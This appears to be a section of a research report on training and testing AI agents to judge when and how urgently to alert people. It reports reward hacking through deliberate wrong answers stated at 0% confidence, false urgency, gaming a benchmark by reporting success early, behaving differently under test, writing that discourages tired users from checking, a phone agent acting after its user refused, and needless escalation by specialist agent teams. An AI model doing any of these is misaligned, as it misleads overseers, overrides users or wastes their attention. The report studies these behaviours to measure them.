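The model trained on factual questions was about as accurate as before (62.1%, down from 63.0%). Its confidence was off by only three points on average on familiar questions, but still off by 21 on unfamiliar ones. The 21-point error is more relevant to agents, because their most important alerts often concern events unlike any in their training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

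Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. With the Brier score counted twice, the average reward for an honest answer is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so giving up on hard questions gets a higher reward. On a set of factual questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on the hardest ones fell from 21% to 10%, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But accuracy hardly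 changed on one of two sets of maths problems, so a faulty reward does not always cause visible damage.

An alerting agent that forecasts whether a disk will fill can't cheat in quite this way, because its answer doesn't affect the outcome. But if it could choose what to forecast, it could improve its score by choosing only almost certain events. The trainer should therefore decide which events the agent forecasts.

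A later method, from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), asks the model for separate numbers for its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer when the answer is wrong. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.50 with the usual reward, 0.20 with the method of Damani and colleagues and 0.16 with the new method. The new method also lost less accuracy than the earlier one. For a Llama model on familiar maths problems, accuracy was 59.5% with the usual reward, 52.1% with the earlier method and 56.7% with the new one.

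Some of that improvement may come from a push towards understatement. With the extra penalties in Lee and Lee's formula, a model no longer scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. If each penalty counted as much as the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by saying 40%. This helps an overconfident model but would make a well-calibrated one underconfident. If an agent reports how sure it is of a danger, understatement could lead to more missed dangers.

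More accurate confidence estimates can save people a lot of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for the first system but 29.6% for the second, probably because the second was better at indicating which of its answers needed checking.

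All these rewards concern the probability of being right. None of them trains an agent to estimate how much harm a delay would cause, which determines the stakes just as much. A trainer could score such estimates against recorded losses, but companies seldom record how much damage an incident would have done if the engineer had not responded until morning.

### Whether to wait before asking

An agent doesn't have to decide at the first sign of trouble. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the filling disk is a real problem, and the engineer could fix it in less than two hours. If the agent waits until five, when the backup should have deleted its temporary files, it will know whether to page the engineer, who will still have time to fix the problem. Waiting reduces the expected cost of paging from $150 to $45 (30% of $150). But if the repair would take three hours, waiting could cost the web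 shop its morning sales.

Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem. At each moment, the agent weighs the value of more evidence against the downside of waiting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the idea to a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through writing an answer. A separate formula, fitted to past attempts, converts the small model's uncertainty about each next word into a probability that it will succeed.

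When the small model has finished and can gather no more evidence, it should escalate if its probability of success is below

*h* − *c*/*W*,

where *h* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *c* is the cost of escalating and *W* is the loss from a wrong answer. With *h* at 90% and *c* at 15% of *W*, the threshold is 75%. Earlier on, it depends on how much the next pieces of evidence are likely to reveal and how much they cost. In Shaikh's simulation, where evidence was cheap, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step and then jumped to 75%. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 62% of tasks at the first word. It ended up with lower accuracy at a higher cost.

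Shaikh also proves a limit on regret, the extra loss an agent incurs because its probabilities are wrong. On average, regret is at most *W* times the gap between the agent's probability and the best estimate the evidence allows. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and the agent's probabilities are off by five percentage points on average, its regret averages at most $50 per decision. The bound supports improving the probabilities before refining the rule for using them.

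The guarantee covers only a single choice between escalating now and finishing alone, and only at the threshold where both options cost the same. At other thresholds, the loss can be much larger. In Shaikh's counterexample, the true probability is 49%, the agent believes 51%, and the resulting loss is 13 times what the simple bound would allow. The bound also assumes that the costs are known. With $200,000 at stake and the same five-point error, it allows an average loss of $10,000, as much as is at stake in the danger to the customer records.

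The bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent's probabilities will be accurate. Shaikh's second result shows that their error shrinks as the number of labelled past attempts grows, but it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed, which Shaikh concedes is false for real text. The most dangerous cases are those in which the model is confidently wrong. When 30% of the failing attempts in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent escalated less often even though it needed more help.

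In a test on 257 programming tasks, a small model solved 62% alone and 75% when it could escalate to a larger model. The two models together generated about as much text as the small model had alone, because the small model abandoned many attempts that were going badly. But the test used one fixed threshold, not the optimal-stopping rule. The helper was also a model, which costs the same at any hour and does not become less responsive after a needless request. For an agent that pages a person, *c* would have to include the effect of the hour and the loss of responsiveness after needless requests.

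### Rewards that go wrong

A company could skip stated probabilities and reward the agent for its alerts, but the result depends heavily on which outcomes earn a reward. If the agent is rewarded each time a person responds, it will learn to make everything sound critical, because false urgency gets responses, as it does when online shops invent deadlines. No training study discussed here used this reward, but a company could introduce it unintentionally by choosing whichever version of an agent gets the fastest replies.

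An agent penalised only for false alarms learns never to send an alert, because silence gets a perfect score, while one penalised only for misses learns to send alerts about everything. A reward that penalises both still needs the right ratio between the penalties, because that ratio determines how likely a problem must be before the agent sends an alert, whether or not the trainer has thought about it.

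In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with this kind of mixed reward. They removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask for the missing facts from a language model playing a human who knew them. Without training, even strong models of the time did badly. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to notice what was missing and ask. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing facts in those tasks.

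The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of missing facts it had found, so that it couldn't do well by staying silent. The trained agent found more of the missing facts and asked fewer useless questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests it had learned something general about when to ask, although each test had only 30 tasks.

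In a task with four missing facts, finding one is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the final point, or 0.55 in all. If the rewards add up, a question is worth asking when it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a missing fact (0.1/0.65). This threshold stays the same whether the answer affects a column heading or the deletion of a database. That was reasonable in the benchmark because every missing fact was essential to the task. But an agent trained on such a reward learns only whether to ask, and has no reason to learn how urgently to ask.

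Another option is to limit how often agents can interrupt. Zhang and colleagues capped the number of questions agents could ask while they worked, but did not train the agents on these limits. Once an agent reached its cap, the system refused further questions and the agent had to carry on alone.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
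| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demands on people's attention by only 16%. A fixed cap does limit the number of interruptions, but it can also block an alert about a real emergency. If the overnight agent may send two pages per shift and has sent both about disks by two o'clock, it cannot report the danger to the customer records at four.

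Exempting emergencies from the budget solves this but gives the agent a reason to call everything an emergency, so someone other than the agent should decide what qualifies. Zhang and colleagues similarly used a separate classifier to exempt messages that a task's rules required, such as identity checks. The classifier agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Instead of setting a limit, an owner could also give the agent a penalty that grows with each page, so that a third page would need larger stakes than the first but would always be possible.

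The right question budget also depends on the model. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that ask better questions should get larger budgets. They also had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, which reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13%. This check removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful ones. Without the record, it removed useful and useless questions at about the same rate. All the users were simulated, so the results don't account for people being asleep or getting annoyed by questions.

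In principle, the best reward reflects what the owner cares about by penalising the agent for the harm that occurs, the burden of each interruption and the future harm from each false alarm. An agent that maximised this reward would follow the threshold rule for alerts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju came close by calculating the right choices from costs, but they trained the model to copy those choices rather than learn from consequences. Learning from consequences would be slow when only one event in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the trainer would need a simulator that shows what would have happened if nobody had acted.

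### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, including through false urgency. In long autonomous tasks, Claude should avoid needless waiting, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work. But it should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, prohibits psychological manipulation more generally, which would cover an invented deadline. It also says that an agent unsure of what its user wants should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

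Both documents describe in words how to compare downsides, and leave the numbers to the model or its owner. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because judgment can adapt to new situations. It makes exceptions where errors are "severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical", and where a lack of firm rules would make manipulation worthwhile. Both reasons apply to some alerts. An owner could require the agent to page someone whenever the probability that customer records are at risk exceeds a set threshold, and let the agent decide what to do about an odd log entry.

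A written principle may still have little effect on what an agent does, just as telling Qwen the costs and asking Zhang's agents for restraint had little effect. Those were instructions in a prompt, though, and training on a document may have a stronger effect. Neither document gives a threshold that an outsider could check against.

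## Testing whether an agent's urgency matches the stakes

A tester can check an agent's alerts without knowing its threshold. The tester gives the agent cases whose stakes other people have already judged, then compares the urgency it chooses with their judgments.

### Reference ratings

For the overnight agent, a tester could ask three experienced engineers to each rate the same 1,000 past events from the company's servers. For each event, they estimate the probability that the problem is real, the loss if it is real and nobody acts before morning, and the time left to prevent that loss. The engineers work separately and don't see what the agent did. They use only the information the agent had at the time, because an engineer who knows that the disk did fill up will find it hard to say that the chance had been 30%.

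Benchmarks differ in how many people decide the right answer. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) created 400 healthcare episodes for *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, and one author decided which ones the agent should hand to a human. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each original case and took the majority view.

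A majority vote doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous, so the tester should also report how often they disagreed. If the engineers disagree about an event's urgency a third of the time, an agent that disagrees with their majority a third of the time may be no worse than another engineer. Weilnhammer and colleagues had coders classify chatbots' recommendations without knowing which chatbot had written them, and did not resolve the coders' disagreements.

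Comparisons can help when raters struggle to put a figure on a loss. Engineers who can't agree whether a fault would cost $500 or $5,000 may still agree that it is worse than another fault. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, a 2026 benchmark, takes this approach with patients' messages by having language models decide which of two patients needs care more urgently.

Language models can rate cases more cheaply than people, but they may misjudge the worst ones. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models graded the severity of attacks on AI agents. Each matched the answer key more than 85% of the time, but all three rated every attack at level six, the highest level, as level four. People should therefore rate at least the cases that might warrant paging someone.

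### Checking each level separately

In this invented example, the agent sent alerts about 200 of the 1,000 events. Each false alert counts as $0 in the average loss.

| Agent's choice | Events | Real problems | Share true | Average loss that prompt action could prevent | Events the engineers would have paged for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 20 | 3 | 15% | $90 | 3 |
| Message | 60 | 51 | 85% | $300 | 6 |
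| Daily summary | 120 | 96 | 80% | $20 | 1 |
| All alerts | 200 | 150 | 75% | $111 | 10 |
| Silence | 800 | 10 | – | – | 2 |

Overall, the agent looks good. Three-quarters of its alerts were true, and it reported 150 of 160 real problems, or 94%. Prompt action could prevent an average loss of $111 per alert. At the costs used earlier ($150 for a page, $10 for a message and $2 for a line in the summary), the average interruption cost $19.

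The pages, however, cost $3,000 and prevented at most $1,800 of losses. Seventeen of the 20 woke the engineer for nothing. The average message concerned a larger loss than the average page, so the worst cases were not concentrated at the top level. The agent paged for only three of the 12 events worth waking someone for. This doesn't show in the overall figures because only one alert in ten was a page.

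Pages can be worth sending even if most are false, as long as the true ones prevent large losses. The tester therefore needs the share of true alerts and the average loss at each level, and the number of serious cases that got a lower-level alert or none. The tester should also report the uncertainty. If three out of 20 pages are true, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

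### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can also give the agent two versions of a case that differ in one respect. The agent's urgency should rise or fall with the stakes if the difference affects them, and stay the same if the difference is only irrelevant pressure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which describes a general method for testing language software, calls the first kind of check a directional expectation test and the second an invariance test. Neither requires an agreed right answer for each case, because the tester only needs to know whether the urgency should change and in which direction.

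| Change to the filling-disk case | Urgency should |
|---|---|
| The disk will be full in one hour instead of four | Rise |
| The disk holds old test data instead of customers' orders | Fall |
| The backup caused the same pattern on each of the last 30 nights | Fall |
| The colleague who reports the problem is furious | Stay the same |
| The subject line of the report is in capital letters | Stay the same |
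| A seller's countdown offers cheap storage for ten more minutes | Stay the same |

Zheng and colleagues used pairs of cases in which the stakes rise in only one version. In one pair, both versions include a patient's routine request for a prescription refill, which the agent should answer if nothing else comes up. In the second version, a later message describes symptoms of a dangerously overactive thyroid, so the agent should escalate. Across all cases where a late warning sign required escalation, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 84%, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B escalated 5%.

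Severity, probability and cost each need their own pairs of test scenarios. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) varied them separately in 900 scenarios where a model could choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. Raising the severity from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased o3's rate only from 40% to 53%, and no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

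The scenarios' points system suggests that the models paid too little attention to probability. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing. Inspecting deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would be worthwhile when 150 × *p* exceeded the deduction. A model should then inspect at two of the four deductions when *p* is 10% and at all four when *p* is 70%, a rise of 50 percentage points. The comparison is rough because some of the problems were described as negligible. Inspecting evidence also differs from alerting a person, though both decisions depend on *p* × *D*.

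The pairs should also cover small and large sums. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of expected value to avoid a gamble at the lowest stakes, but about 15% at $10 million. An agent that handles $20 pricing errors sensibly may therefore behave differently when customer records are at risk.

To test the effect of irrelevant pressure, Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote patients' accounts in more emotional or more hesitant language, or changed or removed the patient's gender. On the original cases, GPT-4o's advice agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the accounts used colourful, emotional language, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

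Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts by accident, and a patient's distress can itself be a symptom, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for physicians but fell by 3.6 for GPT-4o and by 13 and 14 for the two most sensitive models. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures don't describe current models. An agent's owner can use the same safeguard by having engineers rate both versions of each pair.

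An agent that ignores everything would pass every invariance test. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) presents each of 600 requests in four versions: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by what everyone else is doing. The model must comply, refuse or escalate. Of the eight models tested, the two that most often made the same decision on all four versions (87% and 88% of requests) were also the two least accurate. Neither ever escalated a request unnecessarily.

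### Weeks of alerts instead of single cases

Ratings of single cases can't show whether an agent sends too many alerts. An engineer might find each of 40 messages in a day reasonable on its own, but together they would leave little time for work. A tester can check for this by replaying several weeks of logs in order, with the usual proportion of harmless events, and letting the agent keep its normal memory. The tester can then compare the number of pages per shift with a limit such as Google's limit of two.

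In a replay, the timing and repetition of alerts matter as well as their accuracy. A test that recorded only whether a problem existed would count ten alerts about one failing disk as ten successes. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) classifies every alert about a simulated intensive-care stay as a hit, a duplicate during the same episode, too early, too late, or unrelated to any event of the predicted kind.

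*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents wait, using 100 tasks in simulated web applications, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens. Without these 20, an agent could pass nearly every task that required only watching by always reporting success shortly before the ten-minute limit.

GPT-5.4 kept watching to the end in 14 of the 20 quiet tasks when it had a tool that let it sleep for a set time, and in 19 when it had one that waited for a relevant change on the page. In some of the failures, the agent stopped early and correctly reported that nothing had happened, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. The benchmark also measures reaction time, but each run ends with the agent's first report, so it can't show whether an agent would send too many reports over a month.

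*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its 2026 guidance describes test prompts that don't mention evaluation. A replay should also look like an ordinary week at work, with the agent's usual instructions and tools.

### How many trials a rare emergency needs

If an agent misses a share *m* of emergencies, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent test emergencies is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With *m* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. If the agent catches all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%.

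Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for *m*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. The approximation works well when *n* is above 30.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
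|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed for a 1% limit from 300 to about 475. A company with one real emergency a month would need 25 years to collect even 300, so the tester has to create most of the emergencies, for example by breaking things on a copy of the servers. The limit then applies only to emergencies like those in the test.

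The trials also have to be independent. Zheng and colleagues scored their models on 320 episodes, but these were variations on 32 basic situations, and they calculated statistical uncertainty using the 32. Even a perfect score on 32 independent situations would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 9%.

Measuring the false alarm rate also requires a large sample. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. According to the paper, one false positive per 13,000 healthy people would cut the test's positive predictive value from 100% to 4.9%. Even a trial on 13,000 healthy people with no false positives could not rule out a rate three times as high, which would reduce the value to under 2%.

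### Misses that never reach the log

An agent's log shows the alerts it sent and how people responded, but it seldom shows the problems it missed. If a program damages customer records and nobody notices for six months, the log for the night it happened looks the same as any other. A company that reports "no missed incidents" may not have looked for any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long.

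Random checks can easily miss rare problems. The agent in the opening example stayed silent about 9,891 entries, one of which pointed to a real problem. An auditor who checked 300 of them at random would have a 3% chance of finding it. By the rule of three, an auditor who found nothing still couldn't rule out about 100 missed problems. The auditor would do better to concentrate on entries that fell just below the agent's threshold, and to trace every outage or customer complaint back to what the agent saw at the time. The auditor can also plant a few known faults to measure directly how often the agent misses those kinds of fault.

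People's responses are also a poor guide to which alerts were right. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) warns against treating every dismissed alert as wrong, or every task a developer completes as one the agent should have offered to do. An engineer may dismiss a correct alert because they are busy or have already fixed the problem.

### Escalation rates and accuracy

Companies can easily count how often an agent escalates, but the count doesn't show whether it escalates the right cases. Suppose two agents each handle 100 cases, ten of which need a human, and both have an escalation rate of 10%. One escalates exactly the ten cases that need a human, while the other picks ten at random and on average finds one of them.

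Changing how agents work together can greatly increase needless escalations without improving the agents' decisions. Sheshanarayana and Magar compared a single model with a team of four copies. One copy looked for rule violations, one for hidden harm and one for a need for oversight, and then the fourth made the decision. Needless escalations rose from 3.8% to 28.3% of the cases that didn't require escalation, while average accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. Each specialist was looking for a reason not to comply, so the result may not apply to teams with other roles.

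A low escalation rate can be just as misleading. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B never escalated unnecessarily and chose an acceptable action in 91% of episodes with complete and consistent information. But it missed 97% of required escalations, mostly by answering the question itself.

The researchers gave 1 point for each correct decision about whether to escalate, −1 for each needless escalation and −5 for each missed one. Qwen3-1.7B averaged −0.82 points per episode, worse than the −0.38 an agent would have averaged by escalating everything. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 0.38 but still missed 32% of required escalations. The 5-to-1 penalty ratio was assumed rather than based on measured harm, so an owner should choose penalties that fit the job.

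When the researchers added keyword rules that forced escalation after certain phrases, misses fell to between 12% and 24%. But when they reworded the phrases to avoid the listed keywords, the rules matched none of them. That test was deliberately hard, but real patients don't know the keywords and could also describe their symptoms in other words.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that when reviewers tire, the safest escalation rate can be well below 100%. To compare two agents fairly, a tester can adjust their alert thresholds until both catch the same share of real problems, then count each agent's false alarms. The agent with fewer is better at telling real problems from other cases, not just less likely to raise alerts. *PRISM* (2026) reports this comparison for an agent that decides when to offer help.

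### Measuring the people who respond

An alert can have the right urgency level and still fail because of its wording. To test this, an owner could randomly assign engineers to different wordings of the same true and false alerts. In this invented result, each wording appears on 100 true alerts and 100 false ones:

| Wording | Engineers act on true alerts | Engineers act on false alerts |
|---|---|---|
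| "URGENT: database at risk!" | 95 | 90 |
| Deadline, probability, possible loss and a graph | 90 | 40 |

The first wording does better on response rate, with 185 responses to 130. The second gets five fewer useful responses but 50 fewer needless ones, so it is better unless ignoring a true alert is more than ten times as bad as acting on a false one. That might well be the case for a database of customer records, and the owner would then have to keep improving the wording.

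The test should run long enough for people to get tired, since the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code did so more often late in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how people's acceptance rates change with fatigue. It also suggests testing whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could encourage the user to stop checking.

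The tester should also measure what happens after someone responds. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. In the experiment, human workers could on average make up for the AI agent when it reached the limit of its abilities, though this took extra time. Their help was much less effective once a customer had become upset. Those customers may also have had harder problems, but a test that counted only whether the agent escalated would not measure this difference.

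### How aircraft manufacturers test alerts

Aircraft manufacturers test alerts together with pilots' responses to them. The FAA circular recommends evaluating alerts alone and in combination, throughout the relevant phases of flight, with pilots of varied backgrounds and experience. Manufacturers typically combine analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. They check pilots' workload and confusion, and whether each alert leads pilots to the correct procedure. They also have to consider what happens if the whole alerting system fails, or if a single alert fails along with the equipment it monitors.

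Test conditions should resemble real use. The US Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013), a summary of the FAA's guidance, calls for production-quality hardware and for lighting that ranges from darkness to shafts of sunlight.

An owner could give the overnight agent a similar test. Within five minutes, the tester fills a disk, lets a certificate expire and starts damaging a copy of the customer records, then watches which problem the engineer opens first. On another night, the tester cuts the agent's connection to the paging service. If nobody notices until morning, the company needs a separate alert for the agent's own failure, because engineers can't tell a broken agent from one with nothing to report when neither sends alerts. The tester should repeat these exercises whenever the model or its instructions change.

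Testing has limits in aviation too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the FAA's target for catastrophic failures as one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets this target by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore have to rely partly on analysing how components fail, which is much harder for a language model.

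### What current benchmarks leave out

Rabanser and colleagues also developed the measures behind Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which compares 15 agents on general research questions and customer-service tasks. Its 12 measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with rewording and technical faults, predicts its own failures, and avoids serious harm. Its separate scores for calibration and discrimination are the most relevant to alerts. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5.

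The most accurate agent on the tracker completed 80% of its tasks. It scored 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks would fail. The tracker also gave it 0.81 for one minus the Brier score. An agent with the same success rate could have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task. Likewise, if 0.1% of log entries are emergencies, an alerting agent could be perfectly calibrated by giving every entry a 0.1% probability, but this wouldn't help anyone find the emergencies.

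Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. Their separate safety score can also obscure how serious violations are. One agent scored 0.97 because it broke a rule in only 6% of tasks, but the harm from those violations averaged slightly above their medium level.

The tracker measures an agent's confidence in its own work, not its judgment of how urgently a person should act. The other main benchmarks in this section also cover only parts of the problem:

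| Benchmark | What the agent decides | Useful feature | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshanarayana and Magar | Comply, refuse or escalate | Four kinds of pressure | How soon the human must act |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer, ask, decline or escalate | Late and conflicting information | Several experts' ratings |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Home care, a visit, or tests | Direct comparison with physicians | Effects of repeated advice |
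| Tafveez | Inspect evidence or skip it | Separate changes to severity and probability | Alerts to a person |
| Maldaner and colleagues | When to report an event | Tasks in which nothing happens | Differences in severity |

Other benchmarks classify failures in more detail. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests phone agents that act without being asked, separates failing to help from intervening without good reason. It also has a category for agents that ask permission and go ahead after a clear no. In one example, the agent blocked the sender of a message after its user had refused. A tester who checked only whether the agent asked permission would have marked this a success.
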